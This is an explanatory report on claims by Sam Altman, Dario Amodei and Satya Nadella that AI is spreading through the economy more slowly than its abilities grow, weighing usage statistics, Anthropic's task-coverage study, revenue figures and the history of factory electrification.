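# What AI company leaders say about underused AI and slow business adoption

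## What "capability overhang" and "diffusion" mean

Since 2024, the heads of three large AI companies have argued, each in different terms, that artificial intelligence is spreading through the economy more slowly than its abilities are growing. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells subscriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT and charges firms and software developers to use its models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, mainly to businesses. Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which rents out computing power and sells AI assistants, called Copilot, in its office software. All three are responding to the question of why the economy has changed so little if AI is as able as its makers say.

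The evidence mostly supports the premise of that question. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged the effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far, and attributed the recent pickup in US productivity to causes that probably predate generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026. AI companies themselves use AI much more heavily. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labor. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

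OpenAI calls this contrast "capability overhang". *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), a statement of January 18, defined it as the gap between the present abilities of AI systems and the value that most people, firms and countries are "actually capturing from them at scale". Three days later, George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, used the term differently in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). He described an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". This gap between two groups of users would disappear if everybody used AI equally little. The January 18 definition is more demanding because it depends on the value people get from AI, which is much harder to measure.

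Nadella uses his own term, "model overhang", for AI capability growing faster than our ability to use it. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* describes it as abilities in trained models that people will unlock only later, through better prompts, further training or finding the right use.

"Diffusion," an older and more neutral term, means the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the changes in work needed to benefit from it. A company that buys a thousand AI licenses has adopted the technology, but if its staff go on working as before, diffusion has barely begun. Diffusion shrinks an overhang only when firms absorb new abilities faster than models gain them, so the overhang can widen even while adoption rises.

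### The older meaning of "overhang"

In writing about AI safety, "overhang" originally referred to unused computing power. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized a talk he and Carl Shulman had just given on how suddenly very powerful AI might arrive. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first AI with human-level ability would need roughly the largest machine its builders can afford. That would leave little capacity for extra copies, and further gains would have to wait for better hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers would keep improving past the level such an AI requires while researchers search for the missing insight. Once they found it, they would have a "hardware overhang", enough spare computing power to immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and bigger versions. Sandberg concluded that such a late breakthrough would be abrupt and dangerous,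 since most societies would be unprepared.

Later definitions keep the core of this idea. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives. *Computing Overhang*, from LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But writers never settled on one meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that friends gave several different answers when asked what the term meant, and advises people to define it or drop it.

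Altman has used the older sense. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post that *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* dates to February 2023, he argued that building advanced AI sooner would probably make the transition slower and safer "due to less of a compute overhang". The argument still circulates. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an entry on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects it as suicidal, arguing that nobody is close to knowing how to align such systems.

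A third meaning appeared between these two. In *Import AI 310*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of a "capabilities overhang" after reading a list of 137 abilities that language models had acquired unpredictably as they grew (Clark, 2022). He took the list as a sign that "today's models are far more capable than we think". People knew of those abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, and nobody knew what else the models might be able to do, including what harm they might cause.

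"Overhang" has therefore referred to computing power that better algorithms could exploit, abilities that tests had not yet revealed and, since about 2026, abilities that customers are not yet using. The tone has changed as much as the subject. Sandberg feared that stored-up potential would be released all at once, whereas OpenAI complains that it is being released too slowly and proposes more use as the remedy.

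### Three claims that need separate evidence

In its current sense the word tends to carry three claims at once:

1. Existing models could do much more useful work than people give them.
2. The cause lies in users, firms and products, and not in the models.
3. The gap will close, and closing it will bring large economic growth.

Somebody can accept any one of these and doubt the next, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

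The claim that models could do more useful work is the easiest to test. One way is to try them on realistic work, as in GDPval, which OpenAI (2025) built from economically valuable tasks supplied by working practitioners. A better test would compare similar workers with the same model to see whether those who used it more, or for harder tasks, finished more work of the same quality. The claim would be weaker if high scores on isolated tasks did not carry over to whole jobs, where instructions are vague and somebody has to check the result. Heavy use alone is weak evidence. OpenAI's figures on its most intensive users measure the computing power they consume rather than the work they finish.

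Blaming users is more contentious. In *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, The Decoder summed up the message from OpenAI and Microsoft as saying that users, not models, are the bottleneck. That is slightly unfair to Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of products. She wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leader in AI would be whichever company turned research into "undeniably useful" products, which places part of the fault with the sellers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the opposing view. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, written three years after ChatGPT's launch, he argued that its recurring technical problems are inherent in large language models. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the question now is whether such faults still keep firms from relying on them. Nadella partly accepts this criticism.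 He expects developers to build systems of several models, with managed memory and access rights, partly to work around what he calls the "jagged edges" of models, their mix of surprising skill and unexpected failure. If customers need such systems before they can depend on a model, the model is part of the reason adoption is slow.

Two comparisons would help show how much firms and models each limit results. The first is to change the firm while keeping the same model. If training staff, opening up company data or redesigning a process produces much better results, the firm was the obstacle. The second is to change the model while the firm stays the same. If a better model leads to much more useful work without any reorganization, the older model was limiting the firm. Firms often change both at once, which is one reason the argument remains unsettled.

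The claim about growth is the most ambitious and the least supported. OpenAI expects AI to enable "double-digit GDP growth", and Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Amodei as putting the possible rate at 10 to 15 percent a year. The two economists call themselves extremely bullish on AI's abilities, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline, which would itself be enormous. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey is more pessimistic. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he doubts that AI will match even the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year. He does not think the technology is weak, but he argues that it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools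 largely avoided.

A sustained rise in labor productivity (economic output per hour worked) across many industries that use AI would support the claim, and years of deep, widespread use with ordinary growth would count against it. Data center spending is a poor substitute for productivity data, since it can raise GDP before any customer has benefited. Forecasts will not resolve the question either. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula with different assumptions and reach very different conclusions.

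However, the statistics may miss some of the gains. In an article by Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don't*, the Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence says that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data. OpenAI made a similar point in October 2025, when it wrote that AI's gains at work matter economically but not in a way that traditional indicators capture. This may well be right, but it is in tension with a forecast of double-digit GDP growth, because GDP is itself a traditional indicator. Anyone who holds both views should say when they expect the gains to appear in the figures.

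### Factory electrification

Comparisons with electricity are common in this debate, and OpenAI has made one. The history of electricity supports part of the companies' case and complicates the rest.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what the change involved. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

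Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s, some manufacturers moved to "group drive", in which a motor and a short shaft served one cluster of machines. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on each machine, which let owners arrange the floor in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the belts had been, and put up lighter buildings. Toolmakers also had to redesign the machines, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

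Cheaper power was never the main prize. Fuel or purchased electricity made up only about half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of a product. The larger gain came from reorganizing production, and in 1901 one engineer reported that factories often got 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Yet the effect on manufacturing as a whole took much longer to appear, as Devine's figures show:

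| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked in US manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 166.5 |
| 1919 | about 53% | 186.6 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 321.5 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electric motors went from a rarity to more than half of capacity. Output per hour rose by 28 percent over that period, then by 72 percent in the next ten years. This faster growth began about 36 years after factories first used electric motors.

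David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay in switching to electricity to the fact that it was unprofitable to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked. Many firms waited until the 1920s, when investment conditions were favorable, to build new plants around electricity. Productivity growth then sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But David and Wright warn against crediting electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices in a decade, and employers had begun to hire more selectively and keep workers longer.

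This is good evidence that a valuable technology can go underused for decades while its users rebuild around it. It is weaker evidence that the users are the whole problem, because the technology and its supply also had to improve. Most motors delivered less than one horsepower before 1885, the cheaper alternating-current motors could not easily vary their speed, and the price of power from utilities fell substantially only after 1914. Even in the celebrated 1920s, manufacturing output rose by only about 5 percent a year on Devine's figures, and manufacturing was just one sector of the economy. Electricity is also a favorable example because everyone already knows that it proved valuable. AI might spread faster because software does not require a new building, but this history cannot show whether it will.

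### What the companies stand to gain

Companies that sell AI have obvious reasons to call it underused. If a customer sees little return, that explanation puts the fault in how the customer uses the product rather than in the product itself, and it supports buying more. In a statement on January 18, OpenAI said that AI's usefulness will "scale directly with compute power" and that every person, business and country therefore needs access to some compute, which OpenAI sells. It later wrote that its subscriptions and usage-based charges let customers spend more as they find more value. The term "capability overhang" also spread beyond researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos saying that the term had kept coming up there.

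The claim could still be true. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see which features they open, how difficult their requests are and how much computing power each person uses, while most outsiders have to rely on surveys. Admitting that most customers get far less from the product than they could is also somewhat uncomfortable for a business, which makes the admission a little more credible. But the companies choose what to publish, and others can seldom check it. Usage data also doesn't measure the business results that are in dispute. OpenAI can count how many employees asked ChatGPT to summarize a contract, but not how many of their firms closed the deal any sooner.

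## Altman and OpenAI: how much of existing AI goes unused

Well before OpenAI took up the term "capability overhang", Altman argued that existing AI was underused. In June 2025 he told a room of startup founders that there was a "product overhang", meaning that models could do far more than the products people had figured out how to build with them (transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT's Origins, and Building AI Hardware*). Even if models never improved again, he said, there would be a huge amount left to build. He was thinking of reasoning models, then quite new, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. He wanted the founders to act and did not fault users.

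Two months later, on August 10, 2025, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman wrote on X that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan from 7 to 24 percent. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) took the low starting figures as a sign that many people weren't using AI to its fullest extent. However, these are daily figures, which would leave out a weekly user on most days, so they don't show how many people had ever tried a reasoning model.

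The increase is more informative than the starting point because it followed a change to the product, without any training for users. Before GPT-5, people who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. GPT-5 could choose automatically when to use reasoning, and daily use of reasoning rose more than sevenfold among ChatGPT's free users. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures on his blog, inferred from them that few people had ever used the menu to upgrade. This is not a clean experiment, because the model changed along with the menu and people like to try new things, but it suggests that the product had been limiting use.

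Some of the models' ability also went unused because OpenAI lacked the computing capacity to sell more of it. Altman was answering subscribers who were angry that OpenAI had cut how often they could use the best models. LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that he promised higher limits and, within days, an explanation of how the company would make "capacity tradeoffs".

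Altman has also described the gap as one of awareness. In an interview that StationLM summarizes, he called the distance between what AI can do and what the public thinks it can do enormous, because most people still pictured ChatGPT as it was at launch. Public awareness is harder to fix than a missing product or a bad menu, and OpenAI took this broader problem to governments in January 2026.

### The seven-times figure

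OpenAI said on January 18, 2026, that the typical power user uses seven times more "thinking power" than the typical user. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), an OpenAI report for governments published three days later, explains the method. The company looked only at Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models. It compared the user at the 95th percentile with the median user by counting reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces while it works through a problem. Power users used almost three times as much reasoning per message, which implies that they also sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber, even without counting Codex, the company's coding agent.

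Estimating lost value from these counts of computing requires a further assumption, and OpenAI assumes that usefulness rises in direct proportion to computing. If value instead grows with the square root of computing, and a typical user gets $100 of value a month, a power user with seven times the computing would get about 2.6 times the value, or $265. The typical user would then be missing $165 a month, rather than the $600 that direct proportion implies. Under the same square-root assumption, OpenAI's employees would get less than four times the value from 15 times the computing.

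The square root is only an illustration, but some kind of diminishing return is likely, since people tend to bring their most valuable questions first. Altman has described a similar pattern in building models. According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on GPT-5.3 Codex, the Capability Overhang, and Why Anthropic's Attack* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave that February, he said that models improve roughly as the logarithm of the computing, data and ideas that go into them. A logarithm grows even more slowly than a square root. Altman was describing training rather than use, but the pattern makes direct proportion look optimistic.

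Heavy users may also have more work that suits AI. A programmer can give a model hard problems all day, whereas a florist might need it only twice a year, for a supplier's contract. If the florist uses a seventh as much computing as the programmer, she may still be using all she needs. Almost any library would also have a large gap between its top twentieth of users and its median user, but that gap wouldn't show that the median user should borrow more books.

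OpenAI concedes part of this, calling the measure an "imperfect proxy" in its report because it does not capture the most the tools can do. The company thinks the true gap is larger, since the figures leave out its most advanced customers, and it may be right. It also points to its GDPval test, in which GPT-5.2 completed about 70 percent of 1,320 tasks to the standard of industry experts. But the test does not measure how many such tasks a typical subscriber has.

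The evidence linking advanced features to productivity comes mainly from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of these features reported saving more time. Workers whose jobs suit AI would be likely both to use more of the features and to save more time. The German news site heise online objected in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that nobody can derive a productivity gain from OpenAI's usage figures, let alone a causal one. It also gave little weight to the finding that 19 percent of active users on ChatGPT's corporate plan had never used data analysis, since some of them may have no data to analyze. The other 81 percent had tried it, and 86 percent had tried reasoning. At least in large companies, most active users had found the features, but it was unclear how much they benefited from them.

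The comparison between countries is even weaker. Leading countries used three times as much reasoning per Plus subscriber as lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Osborne presented this as proof that advanced use is not confined to rich countries and wrote that the differences "already translate into real productivity gains". OpenAI's own note on method gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that $20 a month is a larger share of income in a poor country, so subscribers there are probably unusually keen. The report contains no data on productivity by country, and OpenAI cannot see how much people use its competitors' models.

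After Davos, Friar, the finance chief, repeated the figure without its qualifications. She wrote that "frontier users" use seven times "the amount of intelligence" of the average user, although the figure counted tokens. In a post quoted in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026), she also reported that for the finance chiefs she met, deployment depended on return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. She called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap". But some of those finance chiefs may be waiting because the product has not proved worth its price.

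### Anthropic's comparison of possible and actual use

A more direct approach is to compare the tasks that AI could speed up with the tasks people actually give it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026) does this using tasks from O*NET, a US database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. To identify which tasks AI could speed up, it uses ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023. They scored a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

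Anthropic's researchers measured actual use from records of Claude usage. They counted a feasible task as covered if they found enough work-related use of Claude for it. They gave full weight to tasks Claude carried out on its own and half weight to tasks in which it assisted a person. They then averaged the scores within each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had jobs with no coverage. The researchers never saw Claude authorize drug refills for pharmacies, for example, though the 2023 ratings mark that task as fully feasible. They say such gaps may be due to legal constraints, software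 requirements, the need for human checking or the limitations of the models themselves.

This is better evidence of an overhang than the seven-times figure because it starts from the work and measures whether AI is used in it. But part of the gap between 94 and 33 percent comes from the scoring. If people used Claude to help with every feasible computing task but never let it work alone, the score would be only about 47 percent. The score also excludes people who do the same tasks with ChatGPT.

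Other features of the method make usage look more extensive than it is. A task counts as covered once enough of it appears in Claude's traffic, even if most workers who do that task have never opened Claude. A score of 33 percent therefore doesn't mean that Claude does, or helps with, a third of the work. The feasibility ratings also date from early 2023, and models can now do much more. It seems safe to conclude that a large gap exists even in the occupations that use AI most, but its size is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show how much closing the gap would be worth, since doubling the speed of a five-minute task is worth very little.

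### From users to products

In February 2026 Altman again stressed tools, saying on TBPN, a technology talk show, that those that make models easy to use would "matter more than intelligence for a little while". At Cisco's AI summit the same month, he said the overhang felt bigger than ever. He added that a few months earlier he would have made an exception for ChatGPT's launch. Asked whether the world was absorbing AI more slowly than he had expected, he agreed and said "I was just naive", according to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026). He was describing an impression and gave no measurement.

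Most of the obstacles he listed were not the fault of users. Companies have no good way to give an agent broad access to their data safely. Software is designed for human users. When Altman's agent read his messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, it marked them all as read, and he lost track of what he still had to answer. The law has no settled way to let an AI listen to a meeting, learn from it and delete the recording. Altman had moved Codex to a second laptop after people persuaded him not to give it full control of his main one. Given his own caution, companies that hesitate to give an agent full control of their computers are arguably being sensible.

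Cisco supplied some evidence for the other side. Its engineers treated Codex as a tool for the first two or three months, until one of them argued for treating it as a teammate. By the time of the summit, the company expected Codex to be writing all the code for one of its security products within weeks. This suggests that how people work with a product matters, although Codex was also improving during those months, and the share of code an agent writes doesn't measure how good the product is.

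In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), recorded in the spring with the head of the payments company Stripe, Altman said that the surge in use seemed to coincide with models "hitting some threshold" in late 2025 and early 2026, especially in coding. If use took off when the models improved, the limits of earlier models were part of the reason use had been low. He also estimated that OpenAI was only about 10 percent of the way to making Codex work for computer tasks other than coding. That part of the overhang needs more product development, rather than user training, before people can use it.

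By August 2026 Altman was blunter, telling the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong to expect quick disruption after GPT-4 in 2023. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, and "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, just as they kept going to Blockbuster's video stores after Netflix began mailing DVDs. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he compared AI with smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the parts existed but nobody had yet had the right idea for the product. "I think this is mostly a product failure," he said.

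If people underuse AI because they lack skill or confidence, training and time should raise their use of the products they already have. OpenAI's January report followed this logic in offering governments skills certificates and education programs. If the product is wrong, those programs will achieve little, and use should jump when somebody builds a better one. Inertia is a third explanation, and it slows the adoption of even a good product. Altman offered both inertia and product failure in one conversation, but they are hard to reconcile because the iPhone succeeded against the same sort of habits.

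Altman's best example was himself. He said he has used computers the same way for 20 years and, even with Codex, still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open. He has unlimited access, expert colleagues and every reason to believe in the product, so the usual explanations for underuse don't apply to him. He blamed a feeling that this is "what it means to work". But some old habits may be worth keeping. He had told Collison that he personally messages a few hundred people at OpenAI a day, without an agent, because the context he picks up is sometimes very helpful. Because an agent could write those messages, they would look like waste in a count of unused AI ability.

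How much Altman conceded is hard to judge. The Next Web points out that he did not say how far off the timelines were or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considers wrong. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time Before AI* called even the admission "a camouflaged sales pitch", since he had already promised a slow and smooth transition in a 2025 essay. On the same podcast, Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-store company Shopify, had said that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs, and that he was rebuilding Shopify himself at night to see what an AI-native version would look like. Altman thought this was true of many software businesses but not of every business. The Federal Reserve economists' finding that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all fits Altman's view better than Lütke's.

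### Late 2026: personal agents and revenue

If the product was the problem, new kinds of product should spread quickly, and AI agents were an early test of this in the autumn of 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. In September, OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, for its more expensive plans. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026).

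Muse's ten million accounts in six weeks are weak evidence for Altman's diagnosis that people will change their habits for the right product. Meta can advertise Muse to the enormous audience of its other apps, and people can open an account without giving the agent access to their inbox. A better test is how many of them still give their agent real work after several months. Dots have been open to ordinary subscribers for only a few days, so it is too early to tell whether people will keep using them.

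OpenAI's revenue is less encouraging. It was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says that it is "rapidly growing", and the longer trend supports this, since Friar had put the equivalent figure for 2025 at just over $20 billion. Two flat months could mean that customers have run out of uses they will pay for, but they could equally mean lower prices or lost customers. Altman told Collison that it is easy to switch from one company's coding agent to another's. Revenue also doesn't measure what customers gain, so a price cut could leave it flat while people get more out of AI.

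The clearest recent case of unused ability came from computer security. In October 2026 Stripe's other founder, John Collison, asked Altman why it had taken so long to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, when models had been good at this sort of work for some time. Altman replied that the models were still improving fairly rapidly, but that people also "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there" (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). In the meantime, the flaws had remained in working software. Altman expects many more such discoveries.

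## Amodei: why businesses adopt AI quickly but not instantly

Altman complains that people leave existing AI unused, whereas Amodei began by asking how much good a far better AI could do and how soon. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he considered the first five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026, but he rejected the idea that it would transform the world within days.

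His reasoning borrows from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way more intelligence may add little to a project that is short of something else. Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from a little more of it. He listed five limiting factors, things other than intelligence that hold back results when intelligence is plentiful:

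- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so testing a cancer treatment takes a minimum time, however clever its designer.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Three bodies pulling on one another in space move chaotically, and even a superb AI could predict their paths only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
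- Constraints from humans. The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can unstir a pudding.

Amodei expected intelligence to eventually find ways around most of these limits, though not physical laws. For instance, it could improve the clinical trial system or speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator. A company's purchasing department is a human constraint, so on this view intelligence should eventually find a way around it too.

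His most specific guess about how benefits spread is that within five to ten years of powerful AI, perhaps half of the health benefits it makes possible could reach even the poorest countries. He was encouraged by the campaign that eliminated smallpox in the 1970s, but he did not derive the figure from anything.

Amodei's essay is a forecast about a future technology. The limiting factors he describes matter once intelligence is abundant, and in 2024 it was still scarce. He did not claim that people were underusing the models of that time, and the essay is not evidence of a capability overhang in 2024.

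### Slow firms and fast startups

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei defended his prediction that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He responded to the objection that companies would adopt AI too slowly for that by agreeing that slow diffusion was "definitely real" and that adoption would take years in some places. His prediction already allowed for this, because he suspected that the technology would be ready in much less than five years and the longer range gave firms time to catch up.

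But Amodei wrote that "diffusion effects merely buy us time." He expects that if established firms are slow, startups will either act as "glue" that makes adoption easier or take those firms' customers. OpenAI treats underused AI as wasted value, while Amodei sees some benefit in the delay because it gives workers and governments longer to prepare.

The argument about startups is convincing in software, where a newcomer needs little capital and customers can switch, but less so for hospitals or banks. A new bank needs a license and the confidence of regulators before it can displace an old one. A startup that sells "glue" still has to persuade the slow firm to buy it. Amodei also wrote that business adoption of AI was growing much faster than that of any previous technology, but he gave no figures.

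The following month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei for details in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described two exponentials, curves that grow by a similar multiple each year. The first is the models' ability, and the second, which follows it, is their spread through the economy. He expected this spread to be faster than that of any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

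His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A lone developer can install it and start work. At a large company, the leaders first have to decide to spend, say, $50 million. They then explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to roll the tool out to 3,000 developers. Lawyers have to review it, security and compliance staff have to approve it, and somebody has to set it up for everyone. Even then, engineers may need to change security permissions or tell Claude to write a replacement for an old program that checks code before release.

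Startups therefore get a new product many months before a large food company does, though Amodei added that many big customers were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. This is fairly good evidence that firms themselves cause some of the delay, because both kinds of customer can buy the same product. The comparison is imperfect, since a startup also has less old software that is hard for an agent to use. The steps he listed end when the developers have the tool. Changes in how they work come afterwards, and similar changes took decades when factories switched to electricity.

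### Betting on the speed of adoption

Amodei's main evidence for fast adoption was Anthropic's revenue. He said the annual rate rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. He told Patel that growth at this pace couldn't continue forever and guessed that it would slow "somewhat" in 2026.

The guess mattered because Anthropic has to commit to data centers a year or two before it can use them. Amodei worked through the choice as it looked at the start of 2026. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, so he could order $1 trillion a year of computing to begin then. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing on earth could stop the company from going bankrupt. The same arithmetic gives much larger gaps for the other cases he mentioned:

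| Growth from $10 billion at the start of 2026 | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Gap to $1 trillion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | none |
| Slightly less than tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

In the $800 billion case, the company surprisingly fails even though its revenue has grown 80-fold in two years, because the example assumes it spends all its expected revenue on computing. Later in the interview, Amodei used a simplified model in which $100 billion of computing supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion would buy about $667 billion of computing and could survive on $800 billion of revenue, but not if revenue grew only fivefold.

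So Amodei ordered less computing than the tenfold curve implied, accepting that he might not be able to serve all the demand. That lends his talk of slow adoption some credibility, because he was staking money on it. Patel thought such caution was more typical of someone who believed trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei denied believing that. He found it hard to see how the industry could fail to be earning trillions a year before 2030. He was unsure how long after powerful AI the money would arrive, and suggested one or two years, or perhaps as many as five.

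The later figures only partly support his guess about the bend. Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17 billion for the third, from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Revenue therefore grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, while tenfold annual growth requires about 78 percent a quarter. Third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times that of a year earlier. If revenue grows by 47 percent again in the fourth quarter, it will reach an annual rate of about $100 billion, almost exactly on the tenfold curve. He will therefore be right about 2026 as a whole only if growth slows further.

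Price cuts explain little of the drop. Anthropic estimated the combined effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would have been about 52 percent. The filing also suggests that Amodei had ordered too little computing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term deals at much higher prices. Its spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, have since grown to about $895 billion, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. They cover several years, so they don't match the trillion-dollar example, but they expose the company to the same kind of error.

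Fast revenue growth is also weaker evidence of broad adoption than it looks. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so revenue can rise sharply because existing customers use more. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Revenue could keep multiplying for some time while most firms continued to use AI as lightly as the Federal Reserve economists found.

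### Patel's objection that "diffusion is cope"

Patel doubted that slow adoption explained much. He called diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse people use when a model can't do something. He argued that hiring a person is expensive and risky, and that a recruit may take months to become useful. An AI can read all of a firm's messages in minutes and share what it knows with its copies, and the firm needs to vet only one copy. Yet employers still go to the trouble of hiring people, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel concluded that AI must lack something employers need.

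Patel suggested that models are held back by their inability to learn on the job. He had tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he couldn't coach it to improve as he would an employee. His human video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like.

Amodei answered that this gap had not held back coding agents. He said few customers complained that Claude was new to their code, because it could read the code before starting work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs is already written down. That seems right, and it is a reason not to assume that other occupations will adopt AI as quickly as programming has. Amodei thought that longer inputs might largely solve the problem, and that there was a good chance models would learn on the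 job within a year or two. He gave about even odds that AI would match an editor with six months' experience within one to three years.

When Patel mentioned people who claim that, apart from diffusion, "we're basically at AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board), Amodei conceded that he did not believe it. If powerful AI existed, he added, everyone in Washington would know. He also acknowledged that models' unreliability at computer use, meaning operating ordinary software through a screen, was one of the things "actually blocking deployment". He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in fifteen months, but he thought the models were not yet reliable enough.

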